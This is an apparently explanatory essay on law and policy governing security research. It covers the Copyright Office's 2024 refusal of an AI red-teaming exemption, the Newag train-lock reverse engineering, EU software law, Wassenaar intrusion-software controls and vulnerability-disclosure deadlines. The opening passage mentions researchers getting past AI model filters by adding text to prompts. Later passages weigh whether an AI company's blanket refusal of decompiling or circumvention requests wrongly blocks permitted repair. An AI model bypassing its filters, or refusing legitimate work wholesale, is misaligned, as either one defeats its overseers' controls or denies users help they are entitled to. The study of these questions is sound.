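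She refused an exemption for research into the trustworthiness of AI systems. Its supporters wanted to test generative AI for biased, sexually explicit or copyright-infringing output, a practice often called red-teaming. They said account requirements, limits on the number of requests and filters on what a model will answer got in their way. Researchers sometimes got past a filter by adding text to a prompt, and some feared this counted as circumvention.

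The Register accepted that the research was probably a lawful use of the systems, but concluded that section 1201 was not the obstacle. The researchers had difficulties because companies ran the models on their own computers and could close accounts for breaking their terms of service, which an exemption would not have changed. She also thought the research was unlikely to involve circumvention as the law defines it, since it was unclear which copyrighted programs, if any, a user reached by getting past a filter.

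A study that the researchers themselves cited supported her view about the cause. It found that independent testing was concentrated on Meta's open-weight models, where researchers had no account to lose. But the National Telecommunications and Information Administration, a Commerce Department agency that advises on these reviews, disagreed with her. It thought that section 1201 did not apply to most of the proposed activities but that certain prompts could fall under the ban, and it believed academics who said the law discouraged their work. The refusal offers researchers some reassurance because it rests partly on the view that their testing probably doesn't break this law, though this protects them less than an exemption would.

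Suzy Wilson of the Copyright Office said the decision was not a judgement on the research, which "simply is not within the scope of 1201", according to IPWatchdog's *Copyright Office Denies Proposed AI Security Research Exemption in Triennial Rulemaking* (2024). The Librarian agreed with the Register that Congress and regulators should give the subject more attention.

The next review is under way. The U.S. Copyright Office's *Tenth Triennial Section 1201 Proceeding, 2027 Cycle* (2026) reports that the Register received 43 renewal petitions and intends to recommend keeping every existing exemption except the one for medical device repair. That exemption drew enough opposition that its supporters must make their case again, and it is among ten classes of proposals open for comment. Supporters' evidence is due on December 7, 2026, opponents' on February 22, 2027, and replies on March 22. Renewed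 exemptions would run from October 2027 to October 2030.

### Green and the free-speech argument

Matthew Green, a computer scientist at Johns Hopkins University, had found flaws in car anti-theft systems and in Apple's iMessage. He said fear of section 1201 had kept him from examining some devices and had discouraged him from publishing a book on getting past access controls. He and Andrew Huang, an inventor who wanted to sell a device for saving and editing protected video streams, sued the Justice Department. They argued that the law violated the First Amendment's protection of free speech.

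During the case, the Librarian granted Green a broader exemption for security research, and Green dropped his claim about breaking locks himself, leaving his claim about the book. The trial judge concluded that the book fell outside the tool ban because its design, use and marketing would be educational, according to extracts from the appeal ruling published on The Volokh Conspiracy, a legal blog. In 2022, the appeals court agreed that publishing the book would not violate the ban.

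Huang had less success. The trial judge found that his device would defeat "virtually every single video content delivery protection system". The appeals court held that section 1201 targets the act of circumvention and the supply of tools, regardless of the ideas the code expresses. Courts can uphold such a law if it serves a substantial public interest and restricts no more speech than necessary, and the appeals court thought section 1201 easily met that test.

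Green and Huang then asked the court to strike down the law's bans as a whole. They pointed out that a film-maker may have a fair-use right to show a clip but no right to break the lock on the disc that contains it. Pillard, writing for the court in August 2024, acknowledged this gap but held that freedom of speech does not include a right to access every work a speaker wants to use. She compared selling circumvention tools to selling lock picks to people who want to break into bookshops. Much of what the law restricts, such as bypassing the software in an alarm clock to repair it, has no connection with speech.

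The plaintiffs also called the Librarian a censor who decides in advance which speakers may break locks. Pillard disagreed because the exemptions concern conduct and leave people free to express the same message by other means. She added that a published exemption may discourage speakers less than fair use does, because speakers know beforehand what the exemption allows. Her reply is persuasive for someone who can break a lock unaided, but it does not help someone who needs a tool that nobody may supply. Pillard left room for future challenges by people who can show that the law unjustifiably restricts their own speech.

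### When an AI model writes the tool

Suppose a farmer asks an AI model to write a program that gets past the lock on a tractor's diagnostic software. If repairing the tractor requires breaking the lock, the exemption covers the farmer's use of the program but not making or supplying it. Section 1201 has no rule written for cases where the supplier is a company whose model produced the code on request.

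The company could argue that it supplies only a general-purpose assistant. A model that also writes letters and spreadsheets is not primarily designed for circumvention and has many other commercial uses. If the company does not advertise it for breaking locks, the model itself should pass all three tests, much as a decompiler should.

A copyright owner could reply that the relevant product is the program the farmer received. Its only function may be to defeat one lock, and the company "provided" it through a paid service. The text of the ban partly supports this argument, because it covers services and components as well as finished products. Corley also lost his case over a program somebody else had written.

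The farmer's own position is uncertain because the list of banned activities begins with "manufacture", which could include making a tool for oneself. That reading would make many exemptions almost useless, since people can rarely break a digital lock without a tool. Congress seems more likely to have meant dealings with other people, because the list ends with "or otherwise traffic in".

None of the decisions described here concerned a tool written by an AI model. The Copyright Office's refusal in 2024 came closest, but it concerned people testing AI systems, not code those systems write for others. The company's liability therefore remains unsettled, though the decisions do suggest that the form of the model's answer matters. An explanation of how a type of lock works resembles Green's book, whereas a finished program that removes the lock resembles DeCSS. An answer that teaches the method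 and includes working code falls between them.

The number of users also matters. In *Green*, the government defended the tool ban as a way to prevent circumvention "on a massive scale". A program that a model writes for one farmer has one user, so it looks more like help with a permitted act than distribution. But the model can write a similar program for everyone who asks, and the combined effect could be close to selling the tool openly. A company setting a rule for its model has to consider all these requests together, even if a court would examine only one.

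Section 1201 would still be a bad test of whether an answer helps attackers, and a company that screened requests only by that test could refuse harmless ones and assist with attacks. The tractor program might violate the tool ban even though it gives nobody access to a stranger's computer. An exploit that takes over other people's routers may not involve a lock on a copyrighted work, and would instead raise questions under computer-intrusion law and perhaps export controls.

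## The Newag trains: reverse engineering for repair

European copyright law explicitly allows copying or altering a program without permission to correct errors. American law leaves much of this to fair use and three-year exemptions. A dispute over software in Polish passenger trains has been testing the European rule since 2022, and a failure in that software could injure people.

### Trains that would not start

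Koleje Dolnośląskie, a regional railway in south-west Poland, owned eleven Impuls trains made by the Polish company Newag. Each train needed a major service after a million kilometres. An independent workshop, Serwis Pojazdów Szynowych (SPS), won the work with a bid of about $5.5 million, which was about $750,000 less than Newag's. These figures come from BadCyber's *Dieselgate, but for trains* (2023), which summarises a talk by the people who later unlocked the trains.

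SPS took the first train apart in early 2022, sent the parts to their makers for checking and reassembled the train following a manual of about 20,000 pages. The on-board computer showed that the train was ready, but no power reached the motors. The second train failed in the same way, and so did an Impuls at another workshop in Szczecin. The railway was soon without its six longest trains and had to cut its timetable. SPS faced penalties of more than $1,000 per day of delay.

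BadCyber reports that Newag refused to help. Newag's *Czy polska kolej jest bezpieczna?* (2025) ("Is the Polish railway safe?") gives a different account, in which SPS asked in April 2022 for a quotation to start one train and Newag asked for more records. In May, Newag replied that data from the train's recorder showed interference with the software, and it wanted the train brought to its own works. SPS denied interfering, said it could not move the train because it had applied for a court expert to inspect it, and asked Newag to send technicians instead.

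Someone at SPS then searched Google for "Polish hackers" and found Dragon Sector, a team known for contests in which players break into systems built for the purpose. Three researchers, Michał Kowalczyk, Sergiusz Bazański and Jakub Stępniewicz, took the job under a signed contract. They had a stalled train, two spare computers and the computer maker's development files, which let them load software but not read the software already installed. They eventually found a way to copy the memory and extended Ghidra, a free decompiler, to handle the unusual processor.

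They made progress by comparing copies from trains that ran with copies from trains that did not, and found that some stored values differed. By then the railway was about to cancel SPS's contract, and the team prepared a computer overnight with the values they thought a working train needed. The train started at 8:42 a.m., 48 minutes before the railway's delegation was due, and SPS kept the contract. *Breaking DRM in Polish trains*, the team's own talk, given under the online names Redford, q3k and MrTick, dates the first unlocking to August.

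### What the researchers reported finding

The team needed months more to work out why the trains had stopped. According to BadCyber, they examined software from 29 trains belonging to several operators and found undocumented behaviour in all but five. One condition disabled a train that had spent at least ten days at certain workshops, identified by their GPS coordinates. Several of these workshops belonged to Newag's competitors. Newag's own site was also included, with an extra condition that the researchers took to be for testing.

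Other trains stopped after a million kilometres, or after somebody installed a replacement component with a different serial number. One train reported a compressor fault on a set date, although mechanics found nothing wrong with the compressor. The researchers also found that the on-board computer sent information about the locks to a device connected to a mobile modem. 404 Media's *Polish Hackers Say Manufacturer's Repair DRM Killed Train's Power, Broke Compressor* adds that locked trains had an altered "emergency stop" signal.

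The team returned trains to service by changing only the controllers' settings, not the control program. Woźniak, in *Newag admits*, an article for the Polish news site OKO.press, explains that the controllers keep the program and the settings in different kinds of memory, much as a home router does. A new version of the program would have needed full recertification before the train could legally carry passengers. One train's lock depended on the calendar rather than a stored value, so the team couldn't remove it by changing settings and left that train unrepaired.

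### Newag's denial and the replies to it

Newag says it has never installed anything intended to make trains fail or to stop competitors from servicing them. It argues that it had no motive, because maintenance is only about 5% of its business and breakdowns damage the reliability record that helps it sell new trains.

Newag argues that any unauthorised interference with a control system endangers traffic and passengers. It wants operators to withdraw every affected train until the holder of the software licence has checked it. It says the researchers did not know the standards for railway safety software and gave instructions for hacking trains by describing their work in public. Other manufacturers' trains use the same controllers, so Newag argues that the danger extends beyond its own products.

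On copyright, Newag says that only someone entitled to use a program may decompile it. It says the railway never bought a licence for the control software, and that neither the railway nor SPS asked for one. It adds that European law guarantees outside workshops the right to repair cars but not trains, so an operator has to secure the documents, software and licences in its contract. Newag also says the researchers knew they were infringing because the train displayed a copyright warning.

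The researchers replied at a German hacker congress that they were "100% certain" of their findings, 404 Media reported. Woźniak has written that the supply contract for the trains SPS serviced expressly allowed maintenance by outside workshops. That weakens Newag's portrayal of the operator as having bought no right to independent service, though permission to service a train may not include a licence to its software.

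Woźniak also asked Newag when the copyright warning appears. A spokesman said the company did not know the conditions "as we are not the authors". The warning seems to have appeared when a train moved even though it had stood still for more than 21 days, one of the conditions for locking it. It is hard to see why a manufacturer that did not know about the locks would treat this as a sign of infringement.

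Somebody probably wrote the locks on purpose, because an accidental fault would be unlikely to contain the coordinates of competing workshops. Poland's national computer emergency team, CERT Polska, considered the researchers' conclusions trustworthy, according to Woźniak. Newag suggested in December 2023 that competitors might have tampered with the software, but stated in its later lawsuit that the researchers had installed no modified software. Somebody else could still have tampered with it, but would have needed access to trains at several operators. Establishing who was responsible would require evidence of how the software was developed and installed, which the researchers did not have.

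### Inquiries and lawsuits

Both SPS and Newag went to the authorities. In June 2022, Newag reported suspected tampering with a train's recorder to prosecutors. SPS complained to the Polish competition office the next month. According to Newag, the office declined to open a case and treated the matter as a civil dispute about access to the control system. Newag notified the internal security agency and military counterintelligence about the control software in April 2023, and did so again that December, six days after the researchers first described their work at a conference.

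After the press took up the story, ROLLINGSTOCK Agency, a trade publisher, reported that antitrust and law enforcement authorities had taken over the case. The Central Anti-Corruption Bureau's *Inspection of the contract for the supply of electric multiple units* describes an audit, begun in March 2024, of another region's contract to buy 17 Newag trains. The auditors were to examine technical solutions that Newag might have used. A parliamentary group held three sessions. According to 38C3's *We've not been trained for this*, the summary of a follow-up talk by the researchers, train operators disclosed at the sessions that they had paid Newag more than €20,000 to unlock one train, which took Newag ten minutes.

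*Litigation over IT scandal involving Newag trains begins* (Krechetov and Savenkova, 2024) reported that Newag had sued SPS and the Dragon Sector researchers in Warsaw, alleging defamation and copyright infringement. The copyright case opened on August 28, 2024, with Newag claiming almost six million złoty, about €1.4 million. The judge refused Newag's request for a private trial. A lawyer at the Stefan Batory Foundation told Woźniak that the suit might be a SLAPP, a lawsuit brought to discourage public debate. As of early December 2026, neither a final judgment on the copyright claim nor official findings on who wrote the locks appear to have been published.

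### What European law allows

The EU's Software Directive of 2009 gives a program's copyright holder control over copying and altering it, but lists acts that need no permission. Two judgments of the EU's Court of Justice have clarified how far that control extends.

| Rule | What it allows | Conditions |
|---|---|---|
| Article 5(1), with *Top System v. Belgium* (2021) | Copying, altering and decompiling a program to correct errors | The person lawfully acquired the program and needs the correction to use it as intended. They may decompile only as far as the correction requires and may not use the results for anything else. A contract may regulate how they make corrections but may not rule out correction altogether. |
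| Article 5(3) | Observing, studying and testing a program to learn the ideas behind it | The person has a right to use the copy and learns while loading, displaying, running, transmitting or storing it as they are entitled to do. A contract cannot remove this right. |
| Article 6 | Decompiling to make an independently created program work with others | The person has a right to use the copy, or acts for someone who does. The information is not already readily available, and they decompile only the parts they need. They may not use the results for other purposes, pass them on unless interoperability requires it, or make a substantially similar program. A contract cannot remove this right. |
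| *Sony v. Datel* (2024) | Changing the variable data that a running program keeps in working memory | The data do not make it possible to reproduce the program or create it afresh. |

Top System had written software for the Belgian government's recruitment office, whose staff decompiled part of it to switch off a faulty function. The company argued that decompiling was lawful only under Article 6. The court held that a lawful purchaser may also decompile to correct errors, "including where the correction consists in disabling a function" (quoted by Woźniak). The judges applied the directive's 1991 predecessor, which had the same rule on errors.

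This seems to fit the trains well, since a function that stops a working train defeats the purpose of its control program. In its lawsuit, however, Newag argues that the researchers found no error and repaired nothing, because they only changed a stored value. Newag concludes that they had no need to decompile the program and that Top System does not protect them. Woźniak compares this to saying that a mechanic who tightened one screw had no need to understand the engine. His reply is persuasive, because nobody outside Newag could have known which value to change without studying the program that used it.

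*Sony v. Datel* concerned add-ons for a handheld PlayStation. The add-ons changed values that a game had placed in working memory, for instance to remove a limit on a racing game's speed boost. The court held that the directive protects a program's code but not those values. Newag's statement that the researchers left its program unmodified therefore supports their case here, although it weakens their case under *Top System*. Unlike the game's values, the train settings were in memory that keeps its contents when the power is off. The court's reasoning probably extends to these settings, but it covers only changing them. To find the right values, the researchers had copied and decompiled the program itself, and they still need an exception for that.

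Their other difficulty is whose rights they were using. The railway bought trains with the software already inside, and the trains would be worth very little without the right to run it. A court could therefore treat the railway as a lawful acquirer even without a separate licence. But Article 5(1), unlike Article 6, does not mention people who act on a user's behalf, so SPS and its researchers have to argue that the railway could delegate its right. For other operators' trains, they would need to show that those operators had agreed.

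Winning on these points would settle only the copyright claim. Railway safety law separately governs who may service a train and what checks it must pass before carrying passengers.

### Repair laws since 2025

Newer laws have given repairers more access to software, mostly in consumer goods. Since June 2025, EU rules have required makers of phones and tablets to give professional repairers the software tools they need when a replacement part must be matched to the device by serial number. A wider EU directive on repair, which member states had to apply from July 31, 2026, covers listed products such as washing machines and phones. Their makers may not use contract terms, hardware or software to obstruct repair unless they have a legitimate reason, which can include protecting intellectual property.

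Under the directive, a phone maker would struggle to justify a lock that disabled a phone after ten days in an independent shop. But trains are not on the directive's list, so it would not have helped SPS.

The EU Data Act, which has applied since September 2025, applies more widely in industry. It lets users of connected products, including businesses, obtain the data those products generate and pass it to a repairer. A railway could perhaps use it to get fault records for a stalled train, but not the train's program code or permission to change that code.

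In the United States, Oregon's repair law has restricted "parts pairing" since January 2025, so makers of many consumer devices can't use software to reject a working replacement part. Similar restrictions took effect in Colorado and Washington in January 2026. These laws require manufacturers to share what they already give their own repairers, but they don't change the federal ban on circumvention tools.

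### Judging the work by the type of system

Suppose SPS had asked an AI model for the same help, and the company running the model had a rule of refusing all requests to decompile railway control software. The rule would have stopped the work at the first copied file, before anyone knew the program contained locks. Passengers would have stayed on overcrowded trains for longer, and the operators might have gone on paying Newag to unlock the disabled trains.

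There is a reasonable case for such a rule. The marginal-risk calculation counts only people who mean harm, but an honest repairer who makes a mistake on a train can also hurt passengers. An estimate for this kind of system has to include accidents, and a model cannot inspect a train before it leaves the workshop. Newag is right that good intentions are not evidence of competence. Even when a repairer only changes a setting, a wrong value can be as dangerous as faulty code.

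The researchers reduced these dangers in ways that a rule about trains would not cover. They worked under contract on known trains standing in a workshop, without having to break into a stranger's system. They tried their changes on spare computers first, and left one train's lock in place because removing it would have meant altering certified software. These precautions don't prove that every train they unlocked was safe, which depends on the checks each train passed afterwards.

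The reverse engineering probably added little to what an attacker could do. The reported locks were specific to Newag's trains, and unlocking a train required access to its on-board computer. Somebody with that access could disable the train in cruder ways. Newag has a stronger argument about the method of reading the controllers, because it could work on other makers' trains and save an attacker weeks. That is a reason to be careful about publishing the method, but a workshop can use it to diagnose a stalled train without publishing anything.

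An AI model would have had less evidence than the researchers, who met their client and saw the trains. It would have had only a copied file and the user's account of where it came from. An intruder with a stolen controller could give the same account and forge a work order to support it. Company rules that single out industrial systems are partly a response to this problem. But a model can still learn something from the request itself. SPS wanted to know why a particular train in its workshop would not start, and answering that does not require a way to reach trains in service or stop them remotely.

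## The Wassenaar controls on intrusion software and the norms of disclosure

Export controls on software take into account whether the software would help someone break into a computer, unlike the restrictions that copyright law and railway safety rules place on reverse engineering. In 2013, a group of governments tried to keep spyware from repressive states by describing what spyware does and requiring licences to sell it abroad. Their description also covered much of the ordinary work of security researchers, who already had their own rules for handling dangerous knowledge.

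These governments belong to the Wassenaar Arrangement, which dates from 1996 and now has 42 member states, including the United States, Russia and nearly every EU country. The members agree on lists of weapons and of civilian goods with military uses, and each applies the lists through its own laws.

### Describing spyware by what it does

The controls followed the Arab uprisings of the early 2010s, when, according to Lawfare, evidence emerged that Western companies' spyware had aided human rights abuses. Operators of one such product, FinFisher, allegedly targeted 77 computers in Bahrain, including those of human rights lawyers and politicians, according to Privacy International's *US Publishes Proposed Rules Implementing 2013 Wassenaar Agreements* (2015).

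The negotiators defined "intrusion software" as software specially designed or modified to avoid detection by monitoring tools, such as antivirus programs, or to defeat a device's protective countermeasures. The software must also extract or alter data, or change "the standard execution path" of another program so that the other program runs instructions supplied from outside. The definition excludes debuggers and reverse engineering tools, such as the decompiler Ghidra.

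The member states restricted exports of the systems and software that people use to generate, operate, deliver or communicate with intrusion software, and of the technical knowledge needed to develop it. They did not restrict exports of intrusion software itself. British officials told Privacy International that doing so would have stopped researchers sharing samples of malicious code. It might also have required anyone who crossed a border with an infected laptop to have an export licence.

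### Ordinary work that fits the description

Many exploits meet the definition of intrusion software, because they get past a device's protections and make a program run the attacker's instructions. Researchers also write exploits, and they build tools that find flaws and generate exploits automatically. The controls applied to these tools. Bratus, Capelis and colleagues (2014) argued in *Why Wassenaar Arrangement's Definitions of Intrusion Software and Controlled Items* that leaving samples of malicious code uncontrolled was not enough, because researchers need to exchange the tools as well.

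They also gave examples from outside security research. Microsoft's Detours library changes the execution path of running programs, and companies use it to apply security patches and find bugs. BlackICE, the first personal firewall for Windows, installed itself by a similar method and let people protect their computers before Microsoft offered anything comparable. Detours is a debatable example because the definition covers only software designed to evade detection or defeat protections, and Microsoft designed it for neither purpose. The objection is much stronger for exploits, because researchers have little interest in an attack that existing protections already block.

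Sergey Bratus, a computer scientist at Dartmouth College, made a more basic objection the following year in *The Wassenaar Arrangement's intent fallacy* (Bratus, 2015). The negotiators had wanted a technical test that did not depend on anyone's intentions. But Bratus pointed out that a program's only "standard" execution path is the one its developers intended, and nobody can reliably work out that intention from the code. Some serious flaws have come from features that programmers added on purpose and forgot about. He concluded that the definition effectively covered anything that makes a program do something its programmers did not intend. This would include most security patches written by outsiders.

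Bratus and his colleagues proposed controlling "exfiltration software" instead, which they defined as software designed to send out data without informed permission from a user, an administrator or whoever created the data. Spyware has to do this to be useful, but a researcher's exploit usually does not. The proposal fit surveillance better, but it would have missed attacks that destroy data or lock it up for ransom without copying it elsewhere. It also depended on permission, which, like intent, an inspector cannot see in the code.

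### The American draft of 2015

EU countries began applying the controls at the start of 2015. In May, the US Commerce Department proposed a stricter version. Its Bureau of Industry and Security's *Wassenaar Arrangement 2013 Plenary Agreements Implementation* (2015) would have required a licence for exports to every country except Canada. The draft expressly covered products for penetration testing, in which people are hired to try to break into a client's systems, and "proprietary research on the vulnerabilities and exploitation of computers". Officials would normally have refused a licence for anything that supported zero-day exploits, which use flaws the maker has not yet fixed.

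Google, whose engineers worked in many countries, objected that it might need thousands or even tens of thousands of licences. Martin and Willis (2015), writing for the company, said the rule could apply to its engineers' emails, bug-tracking systems and even some in-person conversations. They wanted a standing exception for anyone reporting a flaw to the maker. The Electronic Frontier Foundation, a digital rights group, complained that the draft went further than the Wassenaar text and left out its exceptions.

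The Bureau replied that critics had misread the rules. Its officials told Privacy International that they did not intend to control exploits, and that nobody would need a licence to report a vulnerability or present research at a foreign conference. Google's lawyers still thought the text sometimes covered information about vulnerabilities. Vupen, a company that sold exploits to governments, maintained that the new rules covered all exploits. Researchers without a legal department could not be sure which interpretation a prosecutor would choose.

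Privacy International had campaigned against export controls on encryption in the 1990s, but it supported the controls on intrusion software in principle. It argued that governments should not be able to buy spyware for use against dissidents without anyone examining the sale. By 2015, the spyware company Hacking Team said it was complying with the European rules, and German officials confirmed that exporters had applied for licences. The controls had therefore given governments some oversight of the trade, although this does not show that fewer people were spied on.

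### What the later rules exempt

The Bureau of Industry and Security received almost 300 comments on the draft. The United States renegotiated the Wassenaar text with the other members in 2016 and 2017 instead of revising the draft, and they agreed on three changes. The Bureau's *Information Security Controls* (2021) put these into American law and added a broad exception to the licence requirement, License Exception ACE.

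| Subject | 2015 draft | American rule since March 2022 |
|---|---|---|
| Tools used with intrusion software | Controlled if specially designed to generate, operate, deliver or communicate with it | Controlled if specially designed or modified to generate, deliver or exercise "command and control" over it |
| Knowledge exchanged to report or fix a flaw | No written exemption | Exempt when people exchange it for "vulnerability disclosure" or "cyber incident response" |
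| Software limited to basic updates | No written exemption | Exempt if the system's owner or administrator authorises the update and it does not install controlled or intrusion software |
| Destinations | Licence needed everywhere except Canada | No licence needed for most destinations, with limits on certain recipients and uses |

The rule defines vulnerability disclosure as identifying a flaw, reporting or communicating it to the people responsible for fixing it or coordinating the fix, or analysing it with them, so that they can resolve it. The exemption therefore depends on who receives the information and why. It covers technical knowledge but not the controlled tools, so exporters of those tools must rely on License Exception ACE.

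That exception does not apply to the most heavily sanctioned countries or to most government users in a longer list of countries. It also does not apply if the exporter knows, or has reason to know, that somebody will use the item to interfere with information or computer systems without the owner's authorisation. This condition distinguishes a hired tester, who has the owner's authorisation, from an intruder who uses the same tool without it.

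Only 12 people or organisations commented on the new version. Some said researchers often share information about exploits without trying to fix a particular flaw, and asked for a wider exemption. The Bureau left the exemption unchanged in the final rule (Federal Register, 2022) because it believed many of the activities they mentioned, such as describing attackers' techniques, did not need a licence anyway. A company also warned that it would have to check whether foreign bug hunters worked for a government before communicating with them. The Bureau agreed that this would sometimes be necessary but kept the requirement.

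The American rule doesn't cover published software and knowledge. A researcher can post an exploit publicly, but may need to check the rules before sending it privately to a colleague in another country. This seems backwards if the aim is to keep exploits from attackers, but it makes more sense as a way to supervise secret sales to governments, since spyware companies don't want to publish their products.

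### Technique, recipient and use

The Wassenaar controls ran into difficulty because they tried to define danger by a technique that attackers and defenders both need. Ruohonen and Kimppa (2019) reviewed the debate and found many ambiguities in attempts to define cyber weapons rigorously. Unlike the Wassenaar controls, American copyright law regulates circumvention tools by what they are primarily designed to do. After 2017, the Wassenaar members kept their technical definition but exempted knowledge exchanged to fix flaws, and the United States added conditions about the recipient and the intended use.

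A rule based on intended use may be no easier to apply. Bromley and Brockmann (2026), in *Good Practice Guide on Applying Export Controls*, describe an EU provision that lets governments require licences for unlisted surveillance products if the buyer may intend them for repression or serious human rights violations. They found no report of any member state using it. Britain instead lets officials control unlisted goods bound for the police, armed forces or intelligence agencies of embargoed destinations, and it added China to those destinations in 2022. A British official told Bromley and Brockmann that Britain had used these powers against exports of surveillance technology. This is one official's account, but it is plausible that licensing staff can identify a buyer more easily than predict what the buyer will do.

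Governments still disagree about what the technical definition covers. In 2015, British officials told Privacy International that the controls did not cover zero-days. An unnamed government official told Bromley and Brockmann that the controls do cover transfers of vulnerabilities and exploits, unless the transfer is part of vulnerability disclosure. States also differ over whether it counts as an export when a customer abroad uses controlled software on a cloud server without downloading it.

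An AI company that blocked every request involving changes to another program's execution would repeat the original mistake and turn away people writing patches and debuggers. *Policy Pulse* (2026), a security policy newsletter, drew a similar comparison when the US government issued an export order on AI models that year, calling the pattern "familiar". But the later exemptions are hard to apply to a chatbot, because a model has no means of checking whether the user will send its answer to the software's maker or to a criminal, whereas an exporter can investigate a buyer.

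### Private reports and public deadlines

The exemption for vulnerability disclosure protects a practice researchers had worked out for themselves. Some had favoured full disclosure, publishing everything about a flaw as soon as they found it. They argued that vendors often ignored private reports or threatened the people who sent them, and that users had a right to know they were exposed. Vendors replied that early publication helped attackers before anyone could install a fix. Coordinated disclosure is a compromise in which the researcher reports the flaw privately and publishes it once a fix is available or a deadline has passed.

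Project Zero, a Google team that looks for flaws in Google's and other companies' products, sets the best-known deadline. It gave makers 90 days to fix a flaw, and in early 2015 it published flaws that Apple and Microsoft had not fixed in time. After the controversy, it offered 14 more days to companies that had already scheduled a patch, according to MacRumors' *Google Relaxes Project Zero Bug Disclosure Policy* (2015). Security Magazine noted that by 2020, makers were fixing within the deadline 97.7% of the flaws Project Zero reported. This suggests that makers take the deadline seriously, although some would have fixed their products quickly without it.

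From 2021, if a maker fixed a flaw on time, Project Zero waited another 30 days before publishing the details so that users could install the patch. In July 2025, it also began announcing which product had a flaw and when the deadline would expire, about a week after reporting the flaw. Willis (2025) explained that this was meant to help companies that build products from other companies' components. A chip maker may have a fix ready long before a phone maker includes it in an update, and users remain exposed in the meantime.

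Willis said the notices would not help attackers because they contained no technical details. The security writer Bruce Schneier wrote in *Google Project Zero Changes Its Disclosure Policy* (2025) that he had mixed feelings about the change. Even from a product's name, an attacker can learn where it may be worth looking. That was a small risk when an expert needed weeks to find the flaw again, but it grows as AI models make the search easier.

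On November 13, 2026, Project Zero announced that it would tighten its policy because of AI. It dropped the extra 30 days and will shorten the main deadline to 60 days in February 2027 and 30 days in January 2028 (Arghire, 2026, *Google Project Zero Sets Course for 30-Day Disclosure Deadline*). Silvanovich (2026), in *Policy and Disclosure*, wrote that the team now finds several vulnerabilities a week in products where it once found a few a year, and that attackers are also more likely to find the same ones.

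A calculation with invented numbers shows why this second point matters. If attackers have a 1% chance each week of finding a flaw independently, they have about a 12% chance of finding it within 90 days. If better tools raise the weekly chance to 5%, the 90-day chance rises to about 48%. At that higher weekly rate, if the maker fixes the flaw within 30 days, the chance that attackers find it before the fix falls to about 20%.

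These figures assume that the maker can meet the shorter deadline. If it cannot, Project Zero will publish the details while every user is still exposed. *Companies will be given 30-day patch deadlines* (Shepherd, 2026) reports that the policy also applies to open-source software. Volunteers maintain much of this software, and they may be receiving many more reports than before, with no more time to deal with them. Shorter deadlines will therefore protect users only if makers can also fix flaws and deliver patches faster, perhaps with AI.

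Bug bounties give researchers a financial reason to report a flaw privately. Google had paid researchers more than $4 million by July 2015, when Martin and Willis described the market for vulnerabilities as competitive. Companies such as Vupen also wanted exploits, which they sold to government customers who had no interest in having the flaws fixed. But a bounty can require secrecy, as did the music industry prize that Edward Felten's team declined.

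### Whether to publish the exploit

Researchers who agree on a disclosure deadline may still disagree about what to publish then. Users can learn from a short description which product has a flaw and how serious it is, while anyone who downloads a working exploit can test the flaw or use it in an attack.

Bratus defended publishing exploits on scientific grounds. "Exploits are proofs of vulnerabilities," he told Engadget in *Weaponizing code* (2015), and without one a researcher cannot establish that a flaw exists. A maker can dismiss a written description as theoretical more easily than a working program. Network administrators can use a published exploit to check whether a patch protects their systems, and students can learn from it. Skilled attackers may already have their own version, in which case secrecy mainly disadvantages defenders.

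The argument against publishing an exploit is that it gives a reliable tool to people who could not have produced one. Users also install patches slowly. *The find-fix asymmetry* (xm4ch1ne, 2026) puts the usual time for organisations to fix serious flaws at roughly 48 to 76 days. An exploit published on the day of the patch could therefore work against many organisations for more than a month, and the people harmed would have had no say in whether to publish it.

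In *Before We Knew It* (2012), Leyla Bilge and Tudor Dumitraş used records from 11 million computers to identify 18 vulnerabilities that attackers had exploited before the public knew of them. The attacks had gone on for an average of 312 days before disclosure, and afterward their volume rose by as much as 100,000 times. This is strong evidence that attacks spread after a flaw becomes public, but it does not isolate the effect of publishing an exploit. Disclosure often comes with a patch and press coverage, and attackers who know that a fix is coming have a reason to use the flaw while they can. The long period of secret attacks also supports the case for disclosure, since secrecy had not protected those victims.

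Attack tools raise the same dispute. Cobalt Strike is a commercial product that lets professional testers imitate an intruder, and criminals have used it widely. Its main component appeared in more than a quarter of the break-ins that the security company Mandiant investigated in 2021, but in 2% in 2025, according to Help Net Security's *Attackers are handing off access in 22 seconds, Mandiant finds*. A tool built for testers can thus become standard among criminals, but they can also manage without it, so the number of attacks that used Cobalt Strike overstates the number that happened because of it.

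The case for publishing a description of a vulnerability is stronger than the case for publishing a reliable exploit at the same time. Users need to know to install a patch, and administrators can often test their systems with something much less capable than a working exploit. Researchers can also give the software's maker a full proof privately. Delaying publication of the exploit until most users have had time to update keeps many of the benefits of publishing it, although the delay protects users less if attackers can produce an exploit themselves.

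### A patch as a disclosure

A software maker may want to keep a flaw secret, but fixing it changes the program. Anyone with the old and new versions can compare them, which may reveal the flaw. Defenders do this to decide how urgently they need a patch or to write rules for detecting attacks. Attackers do it to exploit the flaw on the many computers that will keep running the old version for weeks.

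David Brumley and colleagues showed in 2008 that software could do much of this work. In *Automatic Patch-Based Exploit Generation is Possible*, they used patches from Windows Update to generate exploits automatically for five Microsoft programs. They acknowledged that their techniques would not work in every case, but warned that distributing a patch gradually could let people who received it early attack those still waiting for it.

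An earlier study, published by Ashish Arora, Anand Nandkumar and Rahul Telang in 2006, found signs of the same problem in attack data. When a software maker patched an undisclosed flaw, attacks on that flaw rose sharply and then gradually declined. Patches for flaws that were already public reduced the number of attacks. One would expect this pattern if some attackers learned of the undisclosed flaws from the patches or the accompanying announcements.

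AI models have made patches much easier to analyse. Silvanovich wrote that attackers can now work out the details of a flaw from its patch almost immediately. She called zero delay between a patch and its exploitation "a reasonable, though imperfect, model of attacker behavior". This judgement, from a team that does similar work, explains why Project Zero abandoned the extra 30 days. Withholding a written explanation after the patch is out may deprive defenders of useful information that attackers can get from the patch.

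### The time from patch to attack

Since 2018, Mandiant, which Google owns, has tracked how quickly attackers exploit new vulnerabilities. It measures the time from a patch's release to the first known attack on the flaw, so a negative number means the attack came first. xm4ch1ne compiled the yearly averages.

| Period | Average days from patch to first known attack |
|---|---|
| 2018–19 | 63 |
| 2020 | 44 |
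| 2021–22 | 32 |
| 2023 | 5 |
| 2024 | −1 |
| 2025 | −7 (estimate) |

Google Cloud's *M-Trends 2026* concluded from the latest figure that attackers now routinely exploit flaws before makers release patches. These numbers are poor evidence that AI analyses patches quickly, though people sometimes cite them for that. An attacker who exploits a flaw before a patch exists cannot have learned of it from the patch. Most of the fall had also happened by 2023, when AI models were far less capable than today's.

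The average can also be negative when most of the flaws are first attacked after their patches. If attackers first use four flaws 20 days before their patches and six others two days after, the average is about −7 days, yet a user who installed each patch immediately would have been protected against six of the ten flaws. The average leaves out the many flaws with no known attacks.

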